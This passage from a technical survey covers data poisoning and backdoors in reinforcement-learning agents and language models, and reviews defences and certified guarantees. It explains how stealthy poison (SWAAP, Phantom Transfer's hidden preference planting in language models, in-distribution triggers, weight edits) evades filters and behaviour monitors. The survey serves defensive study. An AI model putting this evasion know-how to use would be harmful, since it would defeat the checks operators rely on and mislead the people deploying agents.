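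The guarantee holds however the attacker made the backdoor, but it requires a strong assumption about the true answers, which must be close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The best action for a warehouse robot is unlikely to follow such a simple formula, because a few centimetres can decide whether the robot hits a shelf. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data, and they describe their results as preliminary.

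Adversarial training is also meant to remove backdoors without finding them. It can be used on neural networks, for which Goldwasser and colleagues give no general guarantee, but its results depend on whether the trigger falls within the perturbation set.

### Poison that passes as prediction error

Defenders usually filter their data, but attackers can plan for filtering, as Koh and colleagues showed for simple classification tasks. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, using an attack called SWAAP.

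The target is the world model that an agent uses to plan ahead. In the main tests, the developer trained the model on 1,000,000 clean transitions, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could change the recorded next state in up to 10 per cent of the new transitions, and kept the changes close to the size of the model's normal prediction errors.

The table shows five of the 12 tasks. The deviation is the average gap between the recorded next states and the predictions of the original clean model, relative to the size of the predictions.

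| Task | Return, clean data | Return, random changes | Return, SWAAP | Deviation, clean data | Deviation, SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 0.028 | 0.034 |

On the dog-run task, a simulated four-legged robot lost a quarter of its return, while the deviation hardly changed. The attack had less effect on the other tasks in the table, and on the push task, random changes did more harm than the attack.

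The average deviation understates how much the poisoned records stand out, because it includes the 90 per cent of records that the attacker did not alter. If the rise of 0.001 on dog-run came entirely from the altered records, their deviation rose by about 0.01, or a fifth. On cheetah-run the same calculation gives a rise of 0.06, which would roughly triple the normal deviation. These figures are rough because the deviation also varies between runs, but they suggest that a defender should look at individual records as well as the average.

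The researchers also tested a detector called CUSUM. It goes through a run step by step, adds up how far the prediction errors exceed a normal level, and raises an alarm if the total gets too high. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a poisoned run gets a higher score than a clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and version of the attack | AUC | Poisoned runs caught (%) | Clean runs flagged (%) |
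|---|---|---|---|
| Push, crude | 0.864 | 40 | 6 |
| Push, stealthy | 0.509 | 8 | 6 |
| Humanoid-walk, crude | 0.665 | 20 | 10 |
| Humanoid-walk, stealthy | 0.520 | 10 | 10 |

Adding up evidence over time worked against corrupt workers whose gradients all shifted in the same direction. It fails here because the stealthy attack keeps the errors near their normal size, leaving little excess to add up. Even the best result in the table would be hard to use against sparse poison. If one run in a hundred were poisoned, and a detector caught 40 per cent of poisoned runs and flagged 6 per cent of clean ones, only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

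On humanoid-walk, trimming made a somewhat less stealthy version of the attack more damaging. The return fell from 521 to 183 when the developer discarded the 20 per cent of transitions with the largest prediction errors. The researchers suspect that the poison caused the filter to remove clean transitions. If it removed only clean ones, the poison rate would rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent. That is probably too small a rise to explain the drop, because doubling the rate to 20 per cent without trimming still left a return of 317. The discarded clean transitions may have been important for training. Returns varied widely between episodes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

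The strongest results for harm, detection and trimming come from three different tasks. Dog-run had the largest percentage loss of return in the main tests, but the researchers report no CUSUM result for it. The stealthy attack reduced the return by only 8 per cent on push, where the detector lost the most power.

SWAAP also needs a lot of poisoned data. On humanoid-walk, changing 1 per cent of the transitions reduced the return only from 866 to 844. With the number of poisoned transitions held at 500, increasing the fine-tuning data from 5,000 to 25,000 transitions brought the return back up from 521 to 679. Adding clean data therefore weakens this attack, whereas it did not weaken the language-model backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues.

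In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's structure, parameters and training method, and changed the model's internal encoding of each state instead of the raw sensor readings. In a preliminary test, the attacker knew less and used a different model to prepare raw data. The return on push fell from 1,290 to 1,064, but the results varied too much between episodes to show how reliable such an attack would be. The detectors were not designed to catch SWAAP, and the researchers accept that stronger ones might.

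A simple check would catch the basic version of the attack. In a log of complete runs, the next state in one record should match the current state in the record after it, and the two no longer match if the attacker changes only the first. The researchers also tested a version that changes both. With 5 per cent of the transitions poisoned, it reduced the return on humanoid-walk to 784, a loss of about 10 per cent. The check therefore limits the attacker but doesn't stop the attack, and it works only if the operator keeps the runs in order instead of storing the transitions separately.

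### Poison with no suspicious records

All the filters so far look for something wrong with individual records or runs. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison in which almost every record appears harmless. They fine-tuned language models on short, ordinary answers to general questions. The answers did not obviously refer to the attacker's target, but the trained models came to favour it. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

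The researchers measured success by asking a model 50 variations of a question about its favourite person, country or religion and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini after several defences.

| Defence | Catholicism (%) | Reagan (%) | Stalin (%) | United Kingdom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10 per cent of answers | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
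| Filtering by a language model that knew the attack and its target | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Filtering by a classifier trained on the poisoned answers | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences, including the random removal in the first row, which is really a control. The others included two filters based on word frequencies and four that look for outliers in a numerical representation of each answer. None of the word-frequency filters or language-model judges caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, and they flagged clean answers at about the same rate. The same types of filter caught every example of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word, so they can detect some kinds of poisoning.

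The attack survived these defences, but was sometimes much weaker. Rewriting the answers cut its success by more than half for three of the four targets, and the classifier stopped it completely for Stalin. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same poison. A real defender would not have such examples or know the targets.

It is unclear how the answers pass the preference to the model. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects. This would explain why rewriting helped only partly, and why answers to open-ended questions, which allow more choice of words, transmitted the preference better than others. If each answer contributes only a slight tendency, a single answer may contain too little evidence for any filter to flag it, even when the dataset as a whole looks suspicious. This resembles the region in which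 an operator can detect that a dataset is poisoned but can't identify the poisoned records, although nobody has tested whether the theory applies to this attack.

The poison was well hidden but not sparse, since every training example in the main experiments was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not the number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as a set of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data from another source. The experiments covered only preferences, not harmful actions, and did not include reinforcement learning.

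Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where the data came from, looking at the dataset as a whole and auditing the model after training. Their audits had mixed results. When they asked the trained models direct questions, a judge flagged every evaluation of models with the plain preference as suspicious, but also 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

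## Why is a robust policy not enough?

When filters miss poisoned records, the operator can still examine the trained policy. Researchers have developed ways to train robust policies, which keep working when somebody tampers with the agent's sensors. But a robust policy can still pursue the wrong goal, because poisoning changes the goal the agent learns.

### From a false record to a wrong action

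Suppose an attacker edits the warehouse log so that the robot appears to earn 10 instead of −1 whenever it sets down a pallet for bay 7 at bay 9. The error then passes through the learning system in four steps:

1. The log now contains successful deliveries that never happened.
2. The agent raises its Q-value for setting those pallets down at bay 9, and then its Q-values for the steps that lead there.
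3. Bay 9 is closer than bay 7, so its reward comes sooner and counts for more. The agent learns a policy that prefers bay 9.
4. The robot takes pallets for bay 7 to bay 9, although its sensors work perfectly.

Each step relies on the previous step's result being correct. Methods that make the policy robust usually intervene at the third step, when the rewards are already wrong. Other kinds of poison affect different parts of the process. For example, a false next state can distort the agent's world model, or the estimate at the centre of a robust planner's uncertainty set, and the agent then learns a policy for a warehouse that differs from the real one.

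### Training a policy to ignore disturbances

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) develops a widely applicable form of such training. It assumes that an adversary can replace the state s that the agent observes with any state in a set B(s) of nearby ones, such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The true state doesn't change, so a car that observes the wrong position may steer into a wall.

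Simply attacking the agent during training worked badly. Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the usual training loss. For an agent that outputs a number such as a steering angle, the penalty is, apart from scaling factors,

penalty = Σₛ ( max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖² )

Here π(s) is the action at the true state and π(ŝ) is the action at a disturbed one. For each state, the algorithm searches for the disturbance that changes the action most, then trains the policy to reduce that change.

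The table shows the returns of three simulated robots without a disturbance and under the strongest of five attacks on their observations.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Attacks during half of training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168, falling to 734 | 174, falling to 42 | 3,523, falling to 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620, falling to 914 | −11, falling to −12 | 4,912, falling to 2,468 |
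| Humanoid | 5,271, falling to 884 | 234, falling to 98 | 6,624, falling to 6,074 |

The penalty helped in all three cases, and it also improved performance on Humanoid when there was no attack. These are strong results for the problem the method addresses.

However, the penalty does not include the reward. Suppose the robot steers 20 degrees to the left at its true position and 20.5 degrees at the position within 10 centimetres where its steering changes most. The penalty is the same whether that turn leads to bay 7 or bay 9. A policy that chose the same action everywhere would have zero penalty. False rewards affect training through the other part of the loss, and the penalty only makes the robot act on them more consistently.

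The theory behind the method has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that

largest loss of return ≤ α × largest change in action probabilities

where α = 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · (largest possible reward or cost). The left-hand side compares a policy under attack with the same policy left alone. If the policy already delivers to the wrong bay when nobody disturbs it, the loss can be zero. The bound is also very loose. With the robot's γ of 0.99 and its cost of 100 for a collision, α is about 2 million, while the best and worst possible returns are only 11,000 apart. The bound is therefore informative only if no disturbance changes the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly to justify the penalty.

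Such training could still weaken some poison. If a backdoor's trigger is faint enough to lie within B(s), the penalty discourages the policy from acting differently when the trigger appears. But in the Atari tests, B(s) allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of the brightness range, far too little to include a grey square. A few false records surrounded by clean ones might also lose influence, because the penalty encourages the policy to act similarly in neighbouring states. Where clean records are scarce, the same penalty could spread the false preference to nearby states.

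### Planning for disturbed actions

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that stable actions aren't enough even against disturbed observations. In their example, two routes lead home safely, but one passes close to a bomb, where a very small change of action can be disastrous. They therefore train the agent to consider the long-term consequences of the mistakes a disturbance could cause.

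Their method estimates a worst-case Q-value for each action. Let A(s′) be the set of actions that the policy might take in the next state s′ if an adversary disturbed its observation there. The training target is

target = r + γ · (lowest worst-case Q-value among the actions in A(s′))

The agent then learns to choose actions whose ordinary and worst-case values are both high. The worst-case estimate uses transitions the agent has already collected, so it doesn't require training a separate attacker. On the Walker task, Liang and colleagues report 20 per cent more reward than the best earlier method under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and half the running time.

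The method accounts for disturbances to the next action but uses the recorded reward r unchanged. In the earlier junction example, the robot receives −1 for driving on and the best next action is worth 9, so the ordinary target is −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91. If a disturbance could mislead the robot into an action worth only 4, the worst-case target is −1 + 0.99 × 4 = 2.96. An attacker who changes the reward from −1 to 9 raises the ordinary target to 17.91 and the worst-case target to 12.96. The false reward adds 10 to both targets, so planning for the worst disturbance does not offset it.

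Liang and colleagues state that they address attacks after training, not poisoning. The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues also disturb only what a trained agent observes. Neither set of results measures how such a policy performs after learning from false rewards, so the argument that it would remain wrong is based on the formulas. Experiments might show some indirect protection, such as against faint triggers, but the formulas give no reason to expect any against false rewards in general.

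### What an average return hides

Developers often judge a finished policy by its average return. Suppose a policy earns 100 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and −1,000 in the other one. Its average is

(999 × 100 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 98.9

This looks almost as good as a policy that always earns 100, and normal variation can easily hide the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary Hopper agent's return varied so much that an average over 50 episodes had a sampling error of about 2.4 per cent, more than twice the difference here. There is also only a 5 per cent chance that 50 episodes would include the bad one.

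Reporting the worst results would help, but only if the failure occurs during the test. If the 1,000 test episodes include the failure, the average of the worst 1 per cent is −10, which is clearly poor.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the test episodes don't contain its trigger. According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for deployed agents, the trigger may be a single altered observation or a sequence of events over several steps.

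A backdoored agent can do as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a clean agent and a backdoored one to cross a grid with a river of lava. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. The trigger was some extra lava squares that formed a cross with the river, and when it appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* reports attacks that succeeded every time in several environments and hardly affected performance on the intended task.

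The average can also be wrong because the operator measures the wrong thing. If the operator scores test deliveries with a reward model learned from the poisoned log, every pallet at bay 9 counts as a success and the robot gets an excellent score, but the scanner at the bay door would give a different result.

### Removing the trigger from what the agent observes

If testing can't find the trigger, the operator might be able to remove it from the agent's observations. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for users who have received a finished policy and lack the resources to train another.

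The user runs the policy in a clean environment and records the states it observes. The method keeps the combinations of sensor values that vary a lot in these records, which span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace, and removes everything else from each new observation before the policy receives it.

If P denotes this projection and δ the change that a trigger makes to the state s, the policy receives

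P(s + δ) = Ps + Pδ

Suppose one corner of the robot's camera image is always grey in clean runs. A yellow sticker in that corner changes the image in a direction that never varies in those runs, so Pδ is zero and the sticker doesn't affect the policy. The method doesn't require knowledge of the sticker's colour or shape.

Bharti and colleagues prove that the repaired policy comes within ε of the best possible return, even when triggers are present, if the user collects a number of clean interactions of the order of

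D / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

where D is the number of dimensions of the state. The discount factor matters enormously. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 10,000, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100 million. In practice the method can need far less data than this suggests, and it performed well on two Atari games.

The guarantee depends on the trigger lying entirely outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a related defence for agents that control mobile networks, states this assumption. It reports that the agent recovered fully from attacks that satisfied the assumption, even when the defender had only eight clean states. However, an attacker has no reason to choose a trigger that satisfies it.

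### Triggers among normal states

An attacker can build a trigger from things the agent observes every day. The robot often sees a red light, often carries a pallet for bay 7 and often has a low battery, but all three might rarely occur together. Each of them varies in the clean records, so the subspace contains all three directions and every combination of them, including rare ones. The projection therefore leaves the trigger unchanged (Pδ = δ), and the policy receives it in full.

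Researchers call these in-distribution triggers. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) showed that attackers could plant them easily and suggested that they would be harder to detect than patches. In *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues built four environments with such triggers so that others could test defences against them.

Vyas and colleagues tested the defence of Bharti and colleagues against two triggers in the Atari game Breakout. One was a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of the screen. The other was a missing tile in the wall that the player breaks, in an arrangement that looks plausible but practically never arises in play. The defence removed the white square and restored the agent's performance. It did not remove the missing-tile trigger, and the agent played no better than it did without the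 defence. Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, which is presumably why the projection kept those pixels.

Vyas and colleagues tried up to 32,768 clean samples and safe subspaces of up to 28,000 dimensions, but this improved the defence slightly at most. Computing the projection also took several days, longer than training the agent. The experiment covers one trigger in one game, but it is a clear counterexample, and the formula explains why the defence failed.

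In the lava environment, Vyas and colleagues tried to detect triggers from the network's internal activity instead. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of 64 neurons in 10,000 clean episodes to flag anything unusual. The classifiers detected up to 92 per cent of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the clean ones. The network evidently responded differently to the trigger, even though the trigger was made of ordinary lava squares. But if only one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

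### Watching the agent's behaviour

A buyer often can't inspect a policy's neurons, so some defences look only at its inputs and actions. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each step as the agent works.

The operator first runs the suspect agent in a clean environment, for 20,000 episodes in the experiments, and uses these runs to train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is low for combinations of state and action similar to those in the clean runs and high for unfamiliar ones. The model was designed for complete runs, so during operation the monitor joins the steps taken so far to the endings of many recorded runs and calculates the uncertainty of the current step in each. It then averages the middle half of the results and raises an alarm if the average is high.

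Guo and Huang tested this on three Atari games with patches as triggers and on four two-player games. In the two-player games they used the attack from *BACKDOORL* (2021), in which a particular move by the opponent makes the victim lose. They also tested backdoors that an attacker programs as an if-then rule rather than training them into the policy network.

The table shows each defence's AUC for individual steps. PolicyCleanse is a 2023 defence for two-player games that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished policy. STRIP comes from image classification and needs the policy's action probabilities. According to *TrojanWorld* (2026), SHINE uses explanations of the policy's decisions to find the trigger, then retrains the policy to rely on it less.

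| Defence | Patches, learned backdoor | Opponent's moves, learned backdoor | Patches, programmed rule | Opponent's moves, programmed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | not applicable | 0.482 | not applicable |
| PolicyCleanse | not applicable | 0.718 | not applicable | 0.503 |

STRIP did best against learned patches, but STRIP and PolicyCleanse did not work against programmed rules. Guo and Huang explain that a search through the learned policy can't find a rule that was never learned. PolicyGuard and SHINE worked about equally well against both because they use behaviour to detect attacks. SHINE can't run until an episode ends, which is too late to prevent harm in it.

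An AUC of 0.86 still leaves many errors. Against the inception attack, PolicyGuard caught 75 per cent of the triggered steps in Pong and 80 per cent in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the ordinary steps. At that rate, the warehouse robot would set off about 20 false alarms in a clean run of 200 steps. The operator could wait for several alarms in a row, but that would delay the response. Guo and Huang note that their backdoored agents usually needed at least 7 bad steps to lose an Atari game and 10 to lose a two-player one, so a short delay might be acceptable in those games. If a robot turns towards a person, one or two bad steps may be enough to cause harm.

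Guo and Huang also tested an adaptive attack in two of the two-player games. The attacker knew the monitor's model and chose bad actions close enough to normal ones to get ordinary uncertainty scores. At poison rates of up to 40 per cent, the agent didn't learn the backdoor. Above 40 per cent, the attack began to work, but the agent won fewer games without the trigger and its uncertainty scores rose well above normal.

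This is encouraging, because many defences fail their first adaptive test. However, the attacker only added noise to normal actions, and the resulting actions may have been too mild to lose a game reliably. The Atari triggers were patches of random pixels, which look nothing like normal states. Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps get higher scores on average, but they assume that the model represents those steps as further from clean behaviour than ordinary steps. An in-distribution trigger that leads to a plausible action might not satisfy that assumption.

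Poison without a trigger is a more basic problem. If false rewards have taught the robot to take every pallet for bay 7 to bay 9, it will do so in the clean environment too. The monitor then learns from those runs that bay 9 is normal, so it would be more likely to raise an alarm if the robot went to bay 7. The projection method has the same limitation, since removing triggers from the observations can't correct a policy that is wrong even when no trigger is present.

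### Repairing the policy instead

*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) argues that agents should be resilient as well as robust. A resilient agent can recover a good policy after an attack. Complete robustness would require preparing for every weakness in advance, but most weaknesses are unknown until somebody exploits them. Robust training also costs money and may reduce performance.

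Their method deals with attackers who change the physical conditions of training. For example, an attacker might wax the floor of the hall where the robot practises, so that the robot learns to brake much too early for the rough floor of the real warehouse. Every record in the log would be accurate, so a filter for false records would not detect the attack.

Recovery has three stages. During preparation, several agents in similar environments help a central server to learn a shared model of how their environments respond to actions. Each agent adjusts the model using some of its records and tests the adjusted version on others. The server then looks for the starting parameters θ that minimise

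(1/K) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α · gᵢ)

where K is the number of agents, gᵢ is the gradient from agent i's first set of records, α is the size of the adjustment and Lᵢ is the prediction error on its second set. The server therefore learns a model that adapts quickly to a new environment, even if no single version of it is accurate everywhere.

In the diagnosis stage, the poisoned agent runs a few episodes in the environment where it will work and uses them to adjust the shared model. In the recovery stage, it simulates more episodes with the adjusted model and uses them to improve its policy.

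Xu and colleagues tested this with ten agents on a small grid with hills, where the attacker changed the heights. A poisoned agent recovered a good policy after two episodes in the real environment, but an agent that tried to recover without the shared model failed. The method still worked with half of the agents poisoned. With all ten poisoned, it was only slightly slower and less successful, while ordinary averaging of the agents' models failed completely.

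In another test, an agent learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 and was then tested on poles between 0.1 and 0.9 long. With the shared model, it came close to the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. One type of agent did worse when it tried to recover alone than when it kept its poisoned policy, because its own model of the new environment was too inaccurate.

The method needs several related agents, an uncompromised server, and access to the real environment while the policy is still poisoned. For the robot, two episodes would mean 400 steps in a working warehouse with a policy that may brake at the wrong time, so somebody would have to supervise the robot.

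The biggest limitation for poisoned logs is that Xu and colleagues treat the reward function as known. The shared model learns from states, actions and next states, but not from rewards. They mention that an agent could learn the reward function from its runs. If those runs contain false rewards, though, the agent will plan an efficient route to the wrong bay, even with an accurate model of the warehouse. Recovery also can't undo a collision that happened before anyone noticed the problem.

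### Why the finished policy is still worth checking

Unlike checks on the data, checks on the policy don't depend on how the harm got in. They also suit a buyer who has only the trained network and a clean environment, the situation Vyas and colleagues assume.

Even a complete and accurate log may not be enough. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes how an attacker can add a backdoor by altering the weights of a trained network. This leaves no poisoned record for a filter or robust training method to remove. The programmed rules that Guo and Huang tested also involve no poisoned records. A monitor that watches behaviour at least has a chance of detecting all of these, as well as honest mistakes by the developer.

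The simplest check may also be the most useful against false rewards. The operator supervises 100 deliveries and compares each with the record from the scanner at the bay door. A robot that always takes bay 7's pallets to bay 9 will fail on the first such pallet, whether the cause was a false reward, a manipulated training hall or an altered network. The test is reliable because the scanner's records don't come from the log, and someone other than the attacker decided what counts as a delivery.

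## How much poisoning do proven guarantees tolerate?

Comparing deliveries with the scanner's records can show that a robot has learned the wrong bay, but only for the deliveries somebody checks. A certificate is a proven bound on the effect of a stated amount of poisoning, and it also covers cases nobody has tested. It holds whatever the false records look like, so hiding them or varying their pattern does not weaken it. The guarantee depends on how much data attackers can change, which researchers call the poisoning budget.

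### Splitting the log and taking a vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents what it describes as the first such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. The operator splits the trajectories into separate parts, for example 50, and trains one policy on each. The policies then vote on every action.

A formula assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so adding or removing a trajectory changes one part and therefore at most one policy. If the operator assigned trajectories to parts in rotation instead, inserting one would shift all the later ones into different parts and could affect all 50 policies.

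Suppose 33 policies vote to brake, 12 to drive on and 5 to turn. An attacker who corrupts one policy can take a vote from braking and give it to driving on, which shortens the lead of 21 by two. After ten corrupted policies, braking still wins by 23 to 22, but an eleventh would reverse the result. Apart from a small correction for ties,

tolerated changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

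A budget of ten covers adding or removing ten runs but replacing only five, because each replacement removes one run and adds another, possibly in a different part.

With 50 parts, the number of tolerated changes cannot exceed 25, even if all the policies agree. Wu and colleagues' dataset for the Atari game Freeway contained 121,892 trajectories, so 25 was only about 0.02 per cent of them. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each policy less data to learn from. The warehouse log has 500 runs, so each of 50 policies would learn from about ten.

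The vote can be closest when the decision matters most, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the votes from several recent steps. In an example with six policies, the current vote is tied at three each, so one corrupted policy could change the action. Over the last seven steps, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, a large enough margin to withstand two corrupted policies.

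Adding up votes over several steps works only if the right action usually stays the same from one step to the next. In a simulated driving task, voting on each step separately gave an average return of 29.05, about the same as ordinary training (28.90), but adding up votes over four steps lowered it to 13.43.

COPA can also certify a minimum return. It finds the actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every sequence of events that could result, and takes the lowest total reward. The environment must be deterministic. Because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

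### Adding noise to training

Liu and colleagues use random noise to mask the influence of individual records. At each update, their training method draws a random sample of the data, limits how far any one record can move the policy's parameters, and adds noise in proportion to that limit. The technique comes from differential privacy, which is designed to stop outsiders from working out whether a dataset includes a particular person. If changing a record hardly affects the trained policy, an attacker gains little by changing it.

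Because of the noise, training twice on the same log produces two different policies. For any set of possible policies, differential privacy guarantees that

chance after poisoning ≤ e^ε · (chance after clean training) + δ

Here ε limits how much the attacker's changes can matter, and is different from the poison rate. It grows with the number of changes and shrinks as the developer adds noise. The small number δ allows for exceptional cases.

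The first certificate covers the action chosen in a given state. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with separate noise and choose the action that most of them prefer. Suppose 80 per cent of policies trained on clean data would brake and 15 per cent would drive on. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, poisoning can lower the first share to no less than 48 per cent and raise the second to no more than 25 per cent, so braking remains the most common choice. With ε = 1, the limits are 29 and 41 per cent, so the certificate no longer holds. The actual calculation uses wider limits, because 50 policies give only rough estimates of these shares.

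The second certificate concerns expected return. If J is the expected return after clean training and every return lies between 0 and b, then

expected return after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

With J = 90, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the minimum is 0.607 × 89.9, or about 54.5. With ε = 1 it falls to about 33.

The operator also has to estimate J from test runs. Liu and colleagues use 500, and at their confidence level of 99.9 per cent, the true average could be lower than the measured one by up to 8.7 per cent of b. A measured return of 90 would then certify only about 49.

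A stricter way of accounting for privacy gives much better bounds for the same noise. In one Freeway test, the action certificate tolerated an average of 145.5 changed transitions with the stricter method and 18.0 with the simpler one.

Both certificates start from clean data, but an operator may have only a poisoned log. The action certificate is still useful because its proof works in both directions. If the lead is large enough after training on the poisoned log, training on the clean one would have produced the same action. The return certificate is more useful for planning, since an operator who already has the trained policy can measure its return directly.

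The guarantee should also cover some delayed attacks. In differential privacy, anything computed from the trained policy alone keeps the same protection, so if a later training stage uses only clean data and doesn't reuse the log, the return after that stage has the same kind of lower limit. The guarantee would then cover poison that does no harm until online training begins, as in Yu and colleagues' attack, provided the noise also protected the value estimates the agent carries over. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

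### What the 7 per cent figure means

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees that an agent loses less than half its return in Freeway with 7.17 per cent of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. In Breakout, the figures are 2.05 and 0.0075 per cent.

These percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is about 70 of them. If COPA's percentage refers to its own, much larger dataset, 0.008 per cent is about 10. The new method then tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories, not 900 times. The same calculation for Breakout gives about 75 for the new method and 16 for COPA. The new method has the further advantage of covering full-length episodes, random environments and continuous actions such as steering angles.

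The noise reduces performance even if nobody poisons the data. The table shows average returns on clean data at three noise levels. DQN, C51 and IQL are learning algorithms, and HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task and algorithm | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 | 325.7 |
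| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 | 330.1 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 | not applicable |

In Freeway, even the lowest level of noise reduces the return by 16 per cent. The certificate limits further loss from that lower starting point. At the highest noise level, half of the 16.0 return is 8.0, only 40 per cent of the return from ordinary training.

More noise increases tolerance. In Breakout with DQN, the action certificate tolerated an average of 3.4 changed transitions with low noise and 17.7 with high noise. Even the higher figure is less than 0.001 per cent of the dataset's two million transitions. With low noise, the certificate tolerated 3.2 changed trajectories, fewer than COPA's 6.6.

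Actual attacks did less harm than the certificates allow for. With medium noise and 10 per cent of HalfCheetah's trajectories poisoned, the certified minimum was 48.8, but reversing the sign of every reward in those trajectories left a return of 68.5. With 20 per cent poisoned, the minimum was 23.2 and the actual return 61.0. The bound may be overcautious, or a better attack may come closer to it, since reversing rewards is simple and Liu and colleagues didn't tailor it to their defence.

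### Changed runs and changed records

For the same guaranteed return, the method tolerates about ten times as many changed transitions as changed trajectories. However, each trajectory in these datasets contains roughly 1,000 transitions, so an attacker who changes whole trajectories can insert many more false records in total. At the ten-to-one ratio, 70 trajectories in Freeway correspond to about 700 transitions, or 0.035 per cent of the dataset. The tolerated poison rate against an attacker who edits individual records is therefore about 200 times lower than the 7 per cent figure.

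The difference comes from what the training method limits. The trajectory version sets one limit on the combined influence of all the records in a run. The transition version limits each record separately, and the attacker can pick the most damaging records from the whole log. Liu and colleagues add that many of the changed records in a disturbed run are only side effects.

For the warehouse log, a budget of five runs covers 1,000 false records if they are all in five runs, but not six single edits in six different runs. A budget of 50 transitions covers those six edits but not one completely rewritten run of 200 steps. The right choice therefore depends on whether an attacker is more likely to disturb the runs or to edit the log afterwards. Liu and colleagues haven't yet combined both kinds of protection in one training method.

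### Losses that no method can prevent

These certificates compare a poisoned policy with the one the same method would have learned from clean data. Research on corruption-robust reinforcement learning compares the poisoned policy with the best possible policy, to find how much loss no method can avoid. Most of these results concern linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. A table with a separate entry for every pair of state and action is a special case, where d is the number of entries.

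In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker inspects the log and replaces a share ε of its transitions with anything. (Here ε is the poison rate again.) The paper proves that for runs of H steps, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of

d · H · ε

To see why, suppose a table has 1,000 entries and true average rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a log of 100,000 transitions, at least one entry has no more than 100 records. By changing ten rewards (0.01 per cent of the log), the attacker can raise that entry's average by 0.1. An alternative action that is really better by 0.05 then looks worse by 0.05. The learner can't tell whether someone has falsified the rewards or the action with the higher average really is better, so whichever it assumes, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. If it faces this choice at every step of a 200-step run, the wrong assumption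 loses 10 of a possible 200 in reward.

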